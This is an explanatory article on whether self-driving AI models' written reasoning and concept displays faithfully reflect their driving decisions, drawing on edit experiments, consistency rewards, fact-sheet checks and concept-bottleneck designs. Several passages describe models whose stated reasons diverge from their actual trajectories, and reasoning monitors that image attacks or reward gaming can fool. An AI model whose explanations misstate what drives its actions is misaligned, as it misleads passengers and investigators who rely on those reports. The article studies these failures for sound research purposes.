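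For each scene, the researchers let the model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the same model produce a trajectory from the edited text and the same images. Two of the five kinds of edit removed the content, by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision: a language model rewrote it as a contrary one, a fixed template negated it, or a decision from another scene replaced it. For example, "nudge left" for a truck on the right became "nudge right" for a truck on the left.

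A trajectory might shift because the wording changed, even if the meaning had no influence. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is the difference, 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives average distances in metres over the whole trajectory. The tests used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

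| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
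| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing the written reasoning changed the outputs of AutoVLA and ORION more than altering the decision stated in it did. For ORION, rewriting that decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its text moved the path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did, while each of the three changes to its stated decision moved the path by about half a metre or more. So the text can influence this model's driving, but in most scenes the model seems able to get the same information elsewhere. Its largest response, to a rewritten decision, was 19.46% of its response to blank cameras, or about 23% measured at the end of the path.

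That percentage doesn't measure the text's share of the decision. Blank images are unlike anything in normal driving, so the model's response to them is an arbitrary baseline. The average also combines very different manoeuvres. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared stops after 20 metres, while one that keeps its speed covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. If the model fully obeyed a reversal from "stop" to "keep speed", the end of the path would move by 44 metres, whereas obeying a reversed nudge might move it by one metre. The measured average was 2.09 metres, which could mean that Alpamayo-1.5 followed the reversed nudges and mostly ignored the reversed stops.

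The edited text also contradicted the images, and a model may well drive more safely if it relies on its cameras rather than on a false sentence. But if a model can drive without following a sentence that researchers inserted, it can also drive without following a mistaken one it wrote itself, and the passenger would then read a reason for a manoeuvre the car isn't making.

### When the text reads "left" and the car goes right

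The researchers also compared the unedited text with the model's trajectory. For every scene in which the text specified going left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Matching scenes | Share | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
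| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's text predicts well where the car will go, but changing the decision stated in the text hardly changes the path. Both results can hold because the text and the path have common causes. For instance, AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. Text that matches the path is still useful to a passenger who wants to know what the car will do next.

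The Alpamayo models' written reasoning predicted the side on which the car's path would end no better than a coin toss. This may be partly because the models often write about nudges, small sideways movements to leave more room around an obstacle. The training guidelines in *Alpamayo-R1* define a nudge as temporary, so a car that nudges left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane when the 6.4-second path ends. A bend in the road could also hide the nudge. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 96 metres in that time, and on a curve with a radius of 500 metres it ends up about 9 metres to one side of its original heading. A half-metre nudge the other way would not change the side on which the path ends.

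The researchers did not analyse nudges separately, although the mismatches they illustrate for Alpamayo-1.5 are nudges. As a rough calculation, suppose nudges end on either side at random, while turns and lane changes match the text 93% of the time, as AutoVLA's manoeuvres did. If only one scene in five were a turn or lane change, about 91 of the 155 scenes should match, well above the 71 observed. To explain the result, nudges would therefore have to make up nearly all the scenes, unless the car often passes the line it started on when it returns to the lane.

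The near-chance result shows that the stated direction doesn't predict where the path ends, but not that the car passed the truck on the wrong side. Testing that would require measuring the car's largest sideways movement from the centre of its lane in the first few seconds, and counting turns separately.

### Removing the object that the text names

If the text gives a stopped truck as the reason for a manoeuvre, removing the truck from the images should change both the text and the manoeuvre. The KAIST researchers tested this on 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. They used an image editor to erase each object along with its shadows and reflections, and discarded scenes where traces of it remained.

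The models then wrote new reasoning, none of which referred to the missing object as if it were still present. This suggests that the text reflects the changed scene, but a captioning program with no connection to the planner would pass the same test.

The trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the text described a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed almost the same. The paper gives examples of such mismatches but does not report how often they occur. The examples fit the results of Yang, Huang and colleagues, who compared plans for real scenes with and without pedestrians and found that six models, including Alpamayo-1.5, rarely left more room when pedestrians were present. A passenger who sees the text change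 with the scene could easily overestimate how much the planner responds to those changes.

### One sentence for many manoeuvres

Written reasoning carries some information about what a model does in ordinary driving. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY*, gave a separate language model only the text from 1,181 Alpamayo scenes and asked it to predict whether the planned path would end with the car at rest. It was right 84.3% of the time, but only 24.5% of the plans ended in a stop, so always guessing "no stop" would have been right 75.5% of the time. Still, the car planned a stop in 63.6% of the scenes where the language model predicted one, compared with 5.8% of those where the language model predicted that the car would continue.

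The model wrote only 258 different texts for the 1,181 scenes. For 37% of the scenes, the same text also appeared in a scene with the opposite outcome. The most common text, about keeping distance to the vehicle ahead, accompanied 245 plans that covered distances from 10 to 208 metres.

These texts can be true but too general to explain a particular decision. A car is keeping its distance both when it stops behind a stopped vehicle and when it follows another at motorway speed. The text leaves out what an investigator would most want to know, such as the planner's target gap and how quickly it predicted the other vehicle would slow. Feng and colleagues also showed that deliberately altered images can make the planned path unsafe without changing a word of the text, so someone who monitors only the text could miss the danger.

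### The developers' case for reasoning

NVIDIA's researchers argue in *Alpamayo-R1* that reasoning can improve the driving itself, especially in rare situations, and give people something to check. They also criticise the texts used to train earlier models, which often contained vague advice to be cautious, causes irrelevant to the manoeuvre, such as sunny weather, or events that happened only later.

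To label part of the training data, human annotators first marked possible causes in the two seconds before a decision. They used the following six seconds only after that, to identify what the driver did from a fixed list of manoeuvres, and then wrote a sentence connecting the causes to the manoeuvre. Language models labelled most of the 700,000 video segments in a similar way.

The researchers report that in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users than a version trained only on trajectories. In the recorded challenging scenes, training with text cut the error of the best predicted path from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. A version that names its actions but not the reasons for them reached 0.93 metres, so adding the reasons roughly doubled the improvement.

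This is good evidence that training on reasons helps, but the model could benefit from that training without using the text it writes while driving. Learning to write "yield to the cyclist" may teach the network to detect cyclists, and the action decoder can then use that knowledge directly. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most valuable as a training aid. If so, a car could save time by not generating the text while driving. NVIDIA could test whether the finished model uses its text by deleting or changing that text in the same difficult scenes and measuring how much worse the model drives.

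### Rewarding text that fits the trajectory

NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One reward was for consistency. Software converted each trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the behaviour described in the text. The model earned 1 point if both speed and steering matched, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports a 37% improvement in consistency and a 45% improvement in reasoning quality, as graded by another model.

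A model can get the consistency reward by learning to describe the path it would have taken anyway, so the improvement does not show that the path depends on the text. The KAIST results offer a little support for a stronger link between text and path after reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, responded to all three kinds of changed decision. The version of Alpamayo-R1 tested at KAIST was trained without it and responded clearly only to rewritten decisions. But Alpamayo-1.5 was no better than Alpamayo-R1 at matching left and right.

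In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo models on 200 scenes, before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each model's written reasoning fitted the scene. The trajectories often improved after training even when the reasoning was no better, or when the annotator preferred the earlier reasoning.

The researchers then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check each step of a model's reasoning. It checks whether the description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the training data. On a sample of texts, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the step.

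They rewarded a driving model based on both the critic's judgements and the accuracy of its path. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Reward | Average path error | All steps consistent | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
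| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Compared with training for accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points but made the path slightly less accurate. It beat the reward for matching expert reasoning by only 4 points. Gemini also graded these results, so the model may partly have learned to match Gemini's particular grading standards.

In a separate test, the researchers inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both its text and its path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is about two scenes, which the researchers describe as a 1.6-fold improvement.

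Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every consistency check even if it computed its path without using the text. Consistency is necessary for the kind of faithfulness they want, so the critic can detect some unfaithful reasoning, but it cannot confirm that the remaining reasoning is faithful.

### Learning the reasons from another planner

In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) made their training texts from three rule-based planners, whose reasons are known. One planner, for example, generates candidate paths, rejects unsafe ones, scores the rest and picks the best. The researchers ran the planners in simulation, recorded each one's steps and turned them into text covering the scene, the active constraint, the candidates considered and the decision. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write such text and then output the trajectory the planner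 had chosen.

With three cameras, the average error over three seconds fell from 0.47 metres without reasoning to 0.28 with concise text and 0.26 with detailed text. The share of paths that missed the target by more than a set threshold fell from 8.3% to 6.4%. With eight cameras, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.26 metres. Concise text, which takes less computation to generate, provided most of the benefit. All the tests were in simulation and measured how closely the model copied the rule-based planners.

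Gao and colleagues argue that this reasoning is coupled to the motion "by construction". That is true of the rule-based planners, whose recorded steps determined their paths. But the trained network only learns to reproduce the text and the path, so it could write that it rejected a lane change because of a vehicle behind without ever having considered changing lanes. In the toy model above, a and b would still be undetermined even if the training texts were all accurate. The main experiments do not include the edits that would show whether the trained model uses its text.

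### Checking a plan against stated facts

Another approach gives the text a fixed role outside the network. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) left an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged and trained a separate vision-language model to write a fact sheet about each scene, with items such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the vehicle ahead and how far the car can drive before it has to stop.

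Drive-JEPA generates 32 paths and scores them. A rule-based check removes any path that contradicts the fact sheet, for example by crossing the stop line at a reported red light, and the planner takes the highest-scoring path that remains. If the check removes every path, the planner keeps its original choice. Whenever the check changes the path, an engineer can look up which fact caused the change.

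On a benchmark of difficult scenes, the check raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6. The researchers tested whether the facts caused this gain by also switching to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The fact check scored 2.0 points higher than this control (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 4.2), so the difference may be due to chance. With exact facts taken from maps and human labels, the advantage was 3.6 points (interval 1.7 to 5.6). Correct facts can therefore improve the driving, but it is unclear whether the facts this model writes do so.

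Jain and colleagues also supplied the same facts as inputs to two trained components. One, which re-ranks the paths, changed its choice in more than a third of frames when the facts were missing, so it was using them. Yet it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without, a difference within the margin of error. The other component did not benefit either. Both were weak planners to begin with, so a better design might use the facts better. Even then, an engineer would need further tests to tell which fact had changed the choice.

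The fact check leaves a clear record, but the facts in it can be wrong. The simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the 1,221 frames in which the check changed the path. On real images, the fact sheet missed about a third of red lights. When it misses a light, the check doesn't change the path or leave an entry for the engineer to find. The researchers also wrote the fact sheets offline, so the experiment does not show whether the sheets would be ready in time on the road.

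The record also covers only what the check does. If Drive-JEPA brakes for a bridge's shadow and the braking contradicts no stated fact, the path passes the check, and the engineer still has to find out why the planner chose that path.

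## Can the explanation be built into the decision itself?

Jain and colleagues check the output of a planner that nobody can interpret. Other designers try to build the decision from quantities people can name, so that an engineer needs no separate method to explain it.

### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that was right for all of them could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

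An explanation model can also agree with the original model in almost every case and still use different information. Rudin's example is software that predicts from age and criminal history whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data she studied, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well using race, but it would give a false reason for each one. She also objects to attribution maps because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it does with them.

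Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate than black boxes, especially for structured data, such as tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Many developers accept black boxes because they believe this myth. On records from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors. Rudin sees reason to expect similar results elsewhere, because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. A large enough collection of good models probably includes a readable one, although finding it may take a lot of computation and expertise.

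Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes uses when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She says that some application might need a complete black box, but that she had not come across one.

### Readable planning, unreadable perception

The usual reply is that driving starts from camera images rather than tables of data. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) supports Rudin's approach for structured data but warns that equal accuracy may be impossible for images and sounds. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so the car must identify objects in the image before it can apply a list of rules.

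Rudin anticipated this reply and pointed to prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of earlier sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. But the network learns what counts as similar, so a person can see which two patches it matched without knowing why it matched them.

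In a car, each side of this dispute can be right about a different part of the system. Once perception has produced a list of objects and their predicted movements, the planner works with structured data. Look (2026) tested how well readable planners do with such data in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, passes detected objects, forecasts and road areas to a learned planner. Look left the perception unchanged and replaced only the planner with sixteen hand-written ones.

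The best of these first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles. It then adjusts speed and steering to minimise a penalty with terms for comfort, speed, closeness to other vehicles and distance from the path. An engineer can recompute the penalty for any alternative and see which term raised it. In 436 photorealistic simulated scenarios, this planner scored 41.8 out of 100, and UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Seven of the sixteen did worse than UniAD's planner. The best learned model that others had tested on the same scenarios, which used its own perception, scored 44.9.

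The replacement also helped locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of them the hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not determine which part had failed. The hand-written planner had no advantage against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD did not predict the turn. The simulator doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may favour planners that swerve around obstacles.

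This is good evidence that planning need not be a black box, at least with one model's perception. It doesn't help with the car that brakes for a bridge's shadow if perception has misclassified the shadow as a stationary lorry. The planner's reason, "lorry ahead", is readable, but the engineer still has to find out why perception detected a lorry.

### How a concept layer works

A concept layer puts the readable quantities inside the network. One part of the network, g, turns the input x into a score for each named concept, and another part, f, computes the decision from those scores alone:

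c = g(x)

decision = f(c)

Suppose the planned braking is 3 times the score for "stopped vehicle ahead" plus 4 times the score for "pedestrian crossing". If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the car brakes at 2.7 + 0.4 = 3.1 metres per second squared. The engineer can see that the stopped vehicle accounts for most of the braking, and can confirm this by setting its score to zero, which leaves only 0.4. The scores are also ready before the decision, because the network uses them to make it. The rule scores of Ye and colleagues, by contrast, are not used to choose the trajectory they accompany.

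*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes three ways to train the two parts. Developers can train f on correct concept labels, independently of g. They can train g first and then train f on g's scores. Or they can train both together, minimising a weighted sum of concept errors and decision errors. All three need a large set of examples with labelled concepts.

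Changing one score at a time can be misleading because concepts affect one another in the world. If an engineer sets "red light" to zero but leaves "vehicle ahead has stopped" at one, there may be no reason for that vehicle to have stopped. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues criticise ordinary concept layers for ignoring these relations. They instead arrange the concepts according to a causal model, so that changing one concept also changes those it influences.

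Building in the explanation may reduce accuracy only modestly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a text model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in concept layer. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and its shorter training may explain some of the shortfall. However, it has a channel for information that fits none of its more than 33,000 known concepts, and few driving companies have that many concepts labelled.

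### Wrapping an existing planner

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which adds a concept layer to a planner that a company has already trained. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. The final version appeared in *Nature* on September 2, 2026, and its figures may differ from the preprint's.

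The original planner starts with a set of candidate trajectories, 146 in the preprint. An encoder turns the situation into activations, a reward layer uses these to score the candidates, and the car follows the one with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues kept the encoder, froze its parameters, and trained a concept classifier on top of it. The classifier converts the encoder's activations into scores for eight to ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data for the published version contained 130 million examples.

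They then replaced the reward layer with a new one whose only input is the concept scores, and trained it to make the same choices as the original planner. If x is the situation and e the frozen encoder, the two planners compute

original: scores = R(e(x))

wrapped: scores = f(g(e(x)))

where R is the old reward layer, g the concept classifier and f the new reward layer. While the car drives, a display shows the active concepts.

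Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and helped lead the research, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving differed by less than 1% from that of top driving algorithms in a benchmark. This shows that the concept layer did little damage on average, but the wrapped planner doesn't always pick the same trajectory as the original. The preprint gives a "ranker accuracy" of 0.94 to 0.95 without defining it. If this is the share of cases in which the two planners pick the same trajectory, they differ in about one case in 18. Many of those differences may be trivial, since neighbouring candidates can be almost identical.

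### Three tests on a real car

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional test vehicle with a safety driver. They used an experimental planner that, in Tomov's words, "has notable gaps", which made it a good test case for finding faults.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. This intervention ruled out the driver's theory, whether or not CW-Net's explanation was correct. To test CW-Net's explanation, an engineer could replay the scene with the stopped-vehicle score set to zero and check whether the car drives on.

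In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had reacted to them. The display showed no sign of such a reaction, and the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. MIT News reports that, according to later analysis, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking procedure had stopped the car.

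In the remaining test, which involved a parked vehicle, Kenny and colleagues ran a version of CW-Net in parallel with the planner, so the concepts on the display had no influence on the car. The concepts were therefore a post hoc explanation, even if the driver learned from them, and the test cannot support the claim that they caused the behaviour.

In the preprint's online study of 120 participants, those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with a wrong belief about the car's behaviour than those who did not (average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46). The *Nature* version adds larger online studies with situations recorded in Las Vegas. According to MIT News, explanations in these studies significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

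The agreement ratings are weaker evidence, because people might give up a belief just as readily after a plausible false explanation. Giving some participants concept messages taken from other scenes would make a stronger comparison. If only the messages from the correct scene improved predictions, the improvement would have to come from their content.

### What "causally faithful" covers

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the concepts directly determine the driving. For the wrapped planner, this follows from the design, because the new reward layer's only input is the concept scores. If the planner's choice changes, at least one concept score must have changed. Attribution maps and the written reasoning of driving VLAs have no comparable guarantee.

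The guarantee doesn't extend to the original planner. Suppose the encoder has one unit that responds to dark shadows and another that responds to stopped vehicles, and both respond to a certain bridge. The original planner brakes because its reward layer relies on the shadow unit. The wrapped planner's concept classifier uses the vehicle unit, and its new reward layer learns to brake when the "stopped vehicle" score is high. Both planners brake at this bridge, but at the next one, where only the shadow unit responds, only the original brakes. Training the wrapped planner to copy the original rewards it for making the same choices, even if its reasons differ. Rudin described the same problem with the arrest predictions. A company that drives with the original planner but displays concepts from the wrapped one is again explaining a black box with a second model.

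Even in the wrapped planner, a unit may not represent the concept it is labeled with. In the preprint, the concept classifier had a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. If a concept is present in 100 scenes, such a classifier detects it in 77 of them, and also in about 258 scenes where it is absent. This is much better than guessing for a rare concept. If "stopped vehicle" applies to 1% of scenes, picking scenes at random would give a precision of only 1%. But a safety driver who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" would still have good reason to doubt that there is one.

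A report can be wrong about the road and still be faithful to the car's decision. In the cone test, the stopped-vehicle unit could have caused the stop even though the road was clear, and knowing that is useful. It is less useful if the unit really responds to something else, such as any narrow gap, because the driver would then expect trouble near places that look like parked traffic, while the car would stop at narrow gaps. The names that Motzkus and Bernhard gave to the features they found could mislead in the same way.

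The cyclist concept was worse. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.00 in the preprint, so the classifier never correctly recognised a cyclist. Its failure to detect the cyclist in the road test was therefore no evidence about that scene. The score may have been zero because the frozen encoder carried no usable information about cyclists, which would fit the diagnosis that the planner ignored them, or because the training data contained too few cyclists. Only the later analysis established that the planner had not stopped for the cyclist.

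The concept scores also don't show why a concept fired, because everything between the sensors and the concept classifier is the same frozen network. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that people can also apply post hoc methods to models that are interpretable by design, so an engineer could compute an attribution map for the "stopped vehicle" score. A single score is easier to explain than a whole trajectory, but the map would still have all the usual weaknesses of attribution maps.

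Finally, the planner is only one of the components that control a car. A faithful account of the planner could not have explained why the vehicle stopped for the cyclist, because the emergency braking overruled it. Kenny and colleagues also left out a fourth case of unexpected braking because they found that the component that generates candidate trajectories had caused it. If every candidate brakes, the reward layer can only choose between ways of braking. To explain what the vehicle did, engineers would have to log which component produced the final command and examine that component first.

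### Information that leaks through the scores

A concept score can also carry information unrelated to its label. Suppose the score for "close to cyclist" is 0.02 on an empty road and 0.04 when a bridge casts a shadow on it. The display shows "no cyclist" both times, but if the next layer computes braking as 150 × (score − 0.02), the shadow makes the car brake at 3 metres per second squared. Although the decision depends only on concept scores, an engineer who reads them finds no reason for the braking.

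Researchers call this leakage and define it with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the correct labels, Ĉ the network's concept scores and Y the correct decision. A score for concept i leaks if it carries more information than the correct label does, either about the decision or about another concept j:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

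I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a simple demonstration by Mahinpei and others, in which a network classifies handwritten digits as odd or even but has concepts for only two of the ten digits, one odd and one even. Given correct yes-or-no labels for those two concepts, a classifier could get those two digits right but would have to guess the other eight, for an accuracy of about 60%. Networks with continuous concept scores can do much better, because the scores also vary with the shape of the other digits. This leakage occurred even when the researchers trained the concept classifier first, without rewarding it for improving the final answer.

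*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) emphasises that checking the concepts for accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. It proposes training one simple classifier on the correct concept labels and another on the network's concept scores, starting with the concepts least related to the task. If the classifier trained on the scores does better, the scores contain information that the labels do not. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar accuracy on both concepts and task but leak by different amounts.

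CW-Net's design leaves room for leakage. Eight yes-or-no concepts can form only 256 combinations, many of which would rarely occur on a road, yet the wrapped planner apparently reproduces most of the original planner's choices among 146 candidates. Continuous scores make that much easier because they can carry more information than yes-or-no answers. Engineers could test for leakage by rounding each score to 0 or 1 and checking how often the planner still makes the same choice. A large drop in agreement would suggest leakage but not prove it, because the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 can also express a legitimate difference in confidence.

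Rounding is also the simplest way to fix leakage, and another is to train the decision layer on correct concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for how concepts depend on one another, and it showed no leakage in two tests. One test shuffles the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The other test supplies the correct concept values, which should not make the model less accurate. An older method whose final layer uses continuous scores leaked strongly. These were small classification tasks, so the result may not carry over to planners.

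Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage can be a mistake, because a short list of concepts rarely covers everything a task needs. On a bird recognition task with 22 concepts, a model with almost no leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while one with 500 additional unnamed activations was right 73.3% of the time. The second model still responded properly when someone corrected its concepts, because its training had included cases with the concepts set to their correct values. For each bird species, the five largest weights in the two models were mostly on the same concepts.

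In driving, the choice is harder than it looks from these numbers. Nobody would put a car on the road if its planner ignored everything outside its 22 concepts. But a bridge's shadow could affect the braking through the 500 unnamed activations without anyone noticing. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that an incomplete list of concepts limits every concept model. A passenger might accept that, but a crash investigator needs to know at least how much of the decision went through the unnamed activations. An engineer can measure this by holding those activations fixed and rerunning the scene.

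### Other readable designs for driving

In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023), Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues used many more concepts. They collected 643 short scene descriptions, some written by the language model GPT-3.5 and others adapted from a driving dataset. Their network scores how well each description fits each camera image. A second network combines these scores over several frames and predicts the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The table compares its average errors with those of versions without concepts (lower is better).

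| Version | Distance, Comma | Steering, Comma | Distance, nuScenes | Steering, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 643 concepts | 0.97 | 0.70 | 4.21 | 1.89 |
| ResNet features | 3.79 | 0.03 | 26.5 | 5.87 |
| ViT features | 5.23 | 0.06 | 1.31 | 3.75 |
| CLIP features | 7.95 | 0.03 | 5.46 | 0.57 |
| GapFormer, an earlier model | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

On the Comma recordings, mostly from motorways, the concept version predicted distance better than three of the four others but had by far the largest steering error. The figures for each version also vary so much between the two datasets that they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses by using concepts.

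With 643 continuous scores, the concept layer may barely restrict the information passing through it. The CLIP image encoder in the comparison represents each image as 512 numbers. If the concept version uses the same encoder and the concept descriptions are varied enough, the 643 scores determine all 512 numbers apart from their overall scale, so the next network could in principle recover nearly everything the encoder extracted. That network also receives the car's past speed, steering and following distance directly. It could therefore continue the previous steering, in which case the concept scores would describe the scene without explaining the steering.

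*Mosaic*, a framework that combines hand-written and learned planners, makes only the final choice readable. *Mosaic* (2026) collects candidate trajectories from both kinds of planner, discards unsafe ones and scores the rest:

total = (product of three safety scores) × (weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort)

Suppose one candidate has perfect safety scores and an average of 0.6 on the other criteria, for a total of 0.6. Another averages 0.9 on the other criteria, but one of its safety scores is 0.5, which halves its total to 0.45. The car takes the first, and the log contains the full reason for that choice. Unlike CW-Net's concepts, these scores come from stated formulas, so nobody has to guess what they mean. The formulas still depend on predictions of what other road users will do, and they can't explain why a learned planner proposed a trajectory.

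Other planners learn a map of costs for the road around the car and choose the trajectory with the lowest total cost. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) calls such maps an interpretable interface but notes that they have often led to weaker planning than predicting the trajectory directly, partly because much of their training covers places the car cannot reach. Its planner therefore learns costs only for positions the car can reach. If the car brakes under the bridge, the engineer can see a high cost on the shaded asphalt. But because the network learned that cost from data, the map doesn't show whether it mistook the shadow for a lorry or for the mouth of a tunnel.
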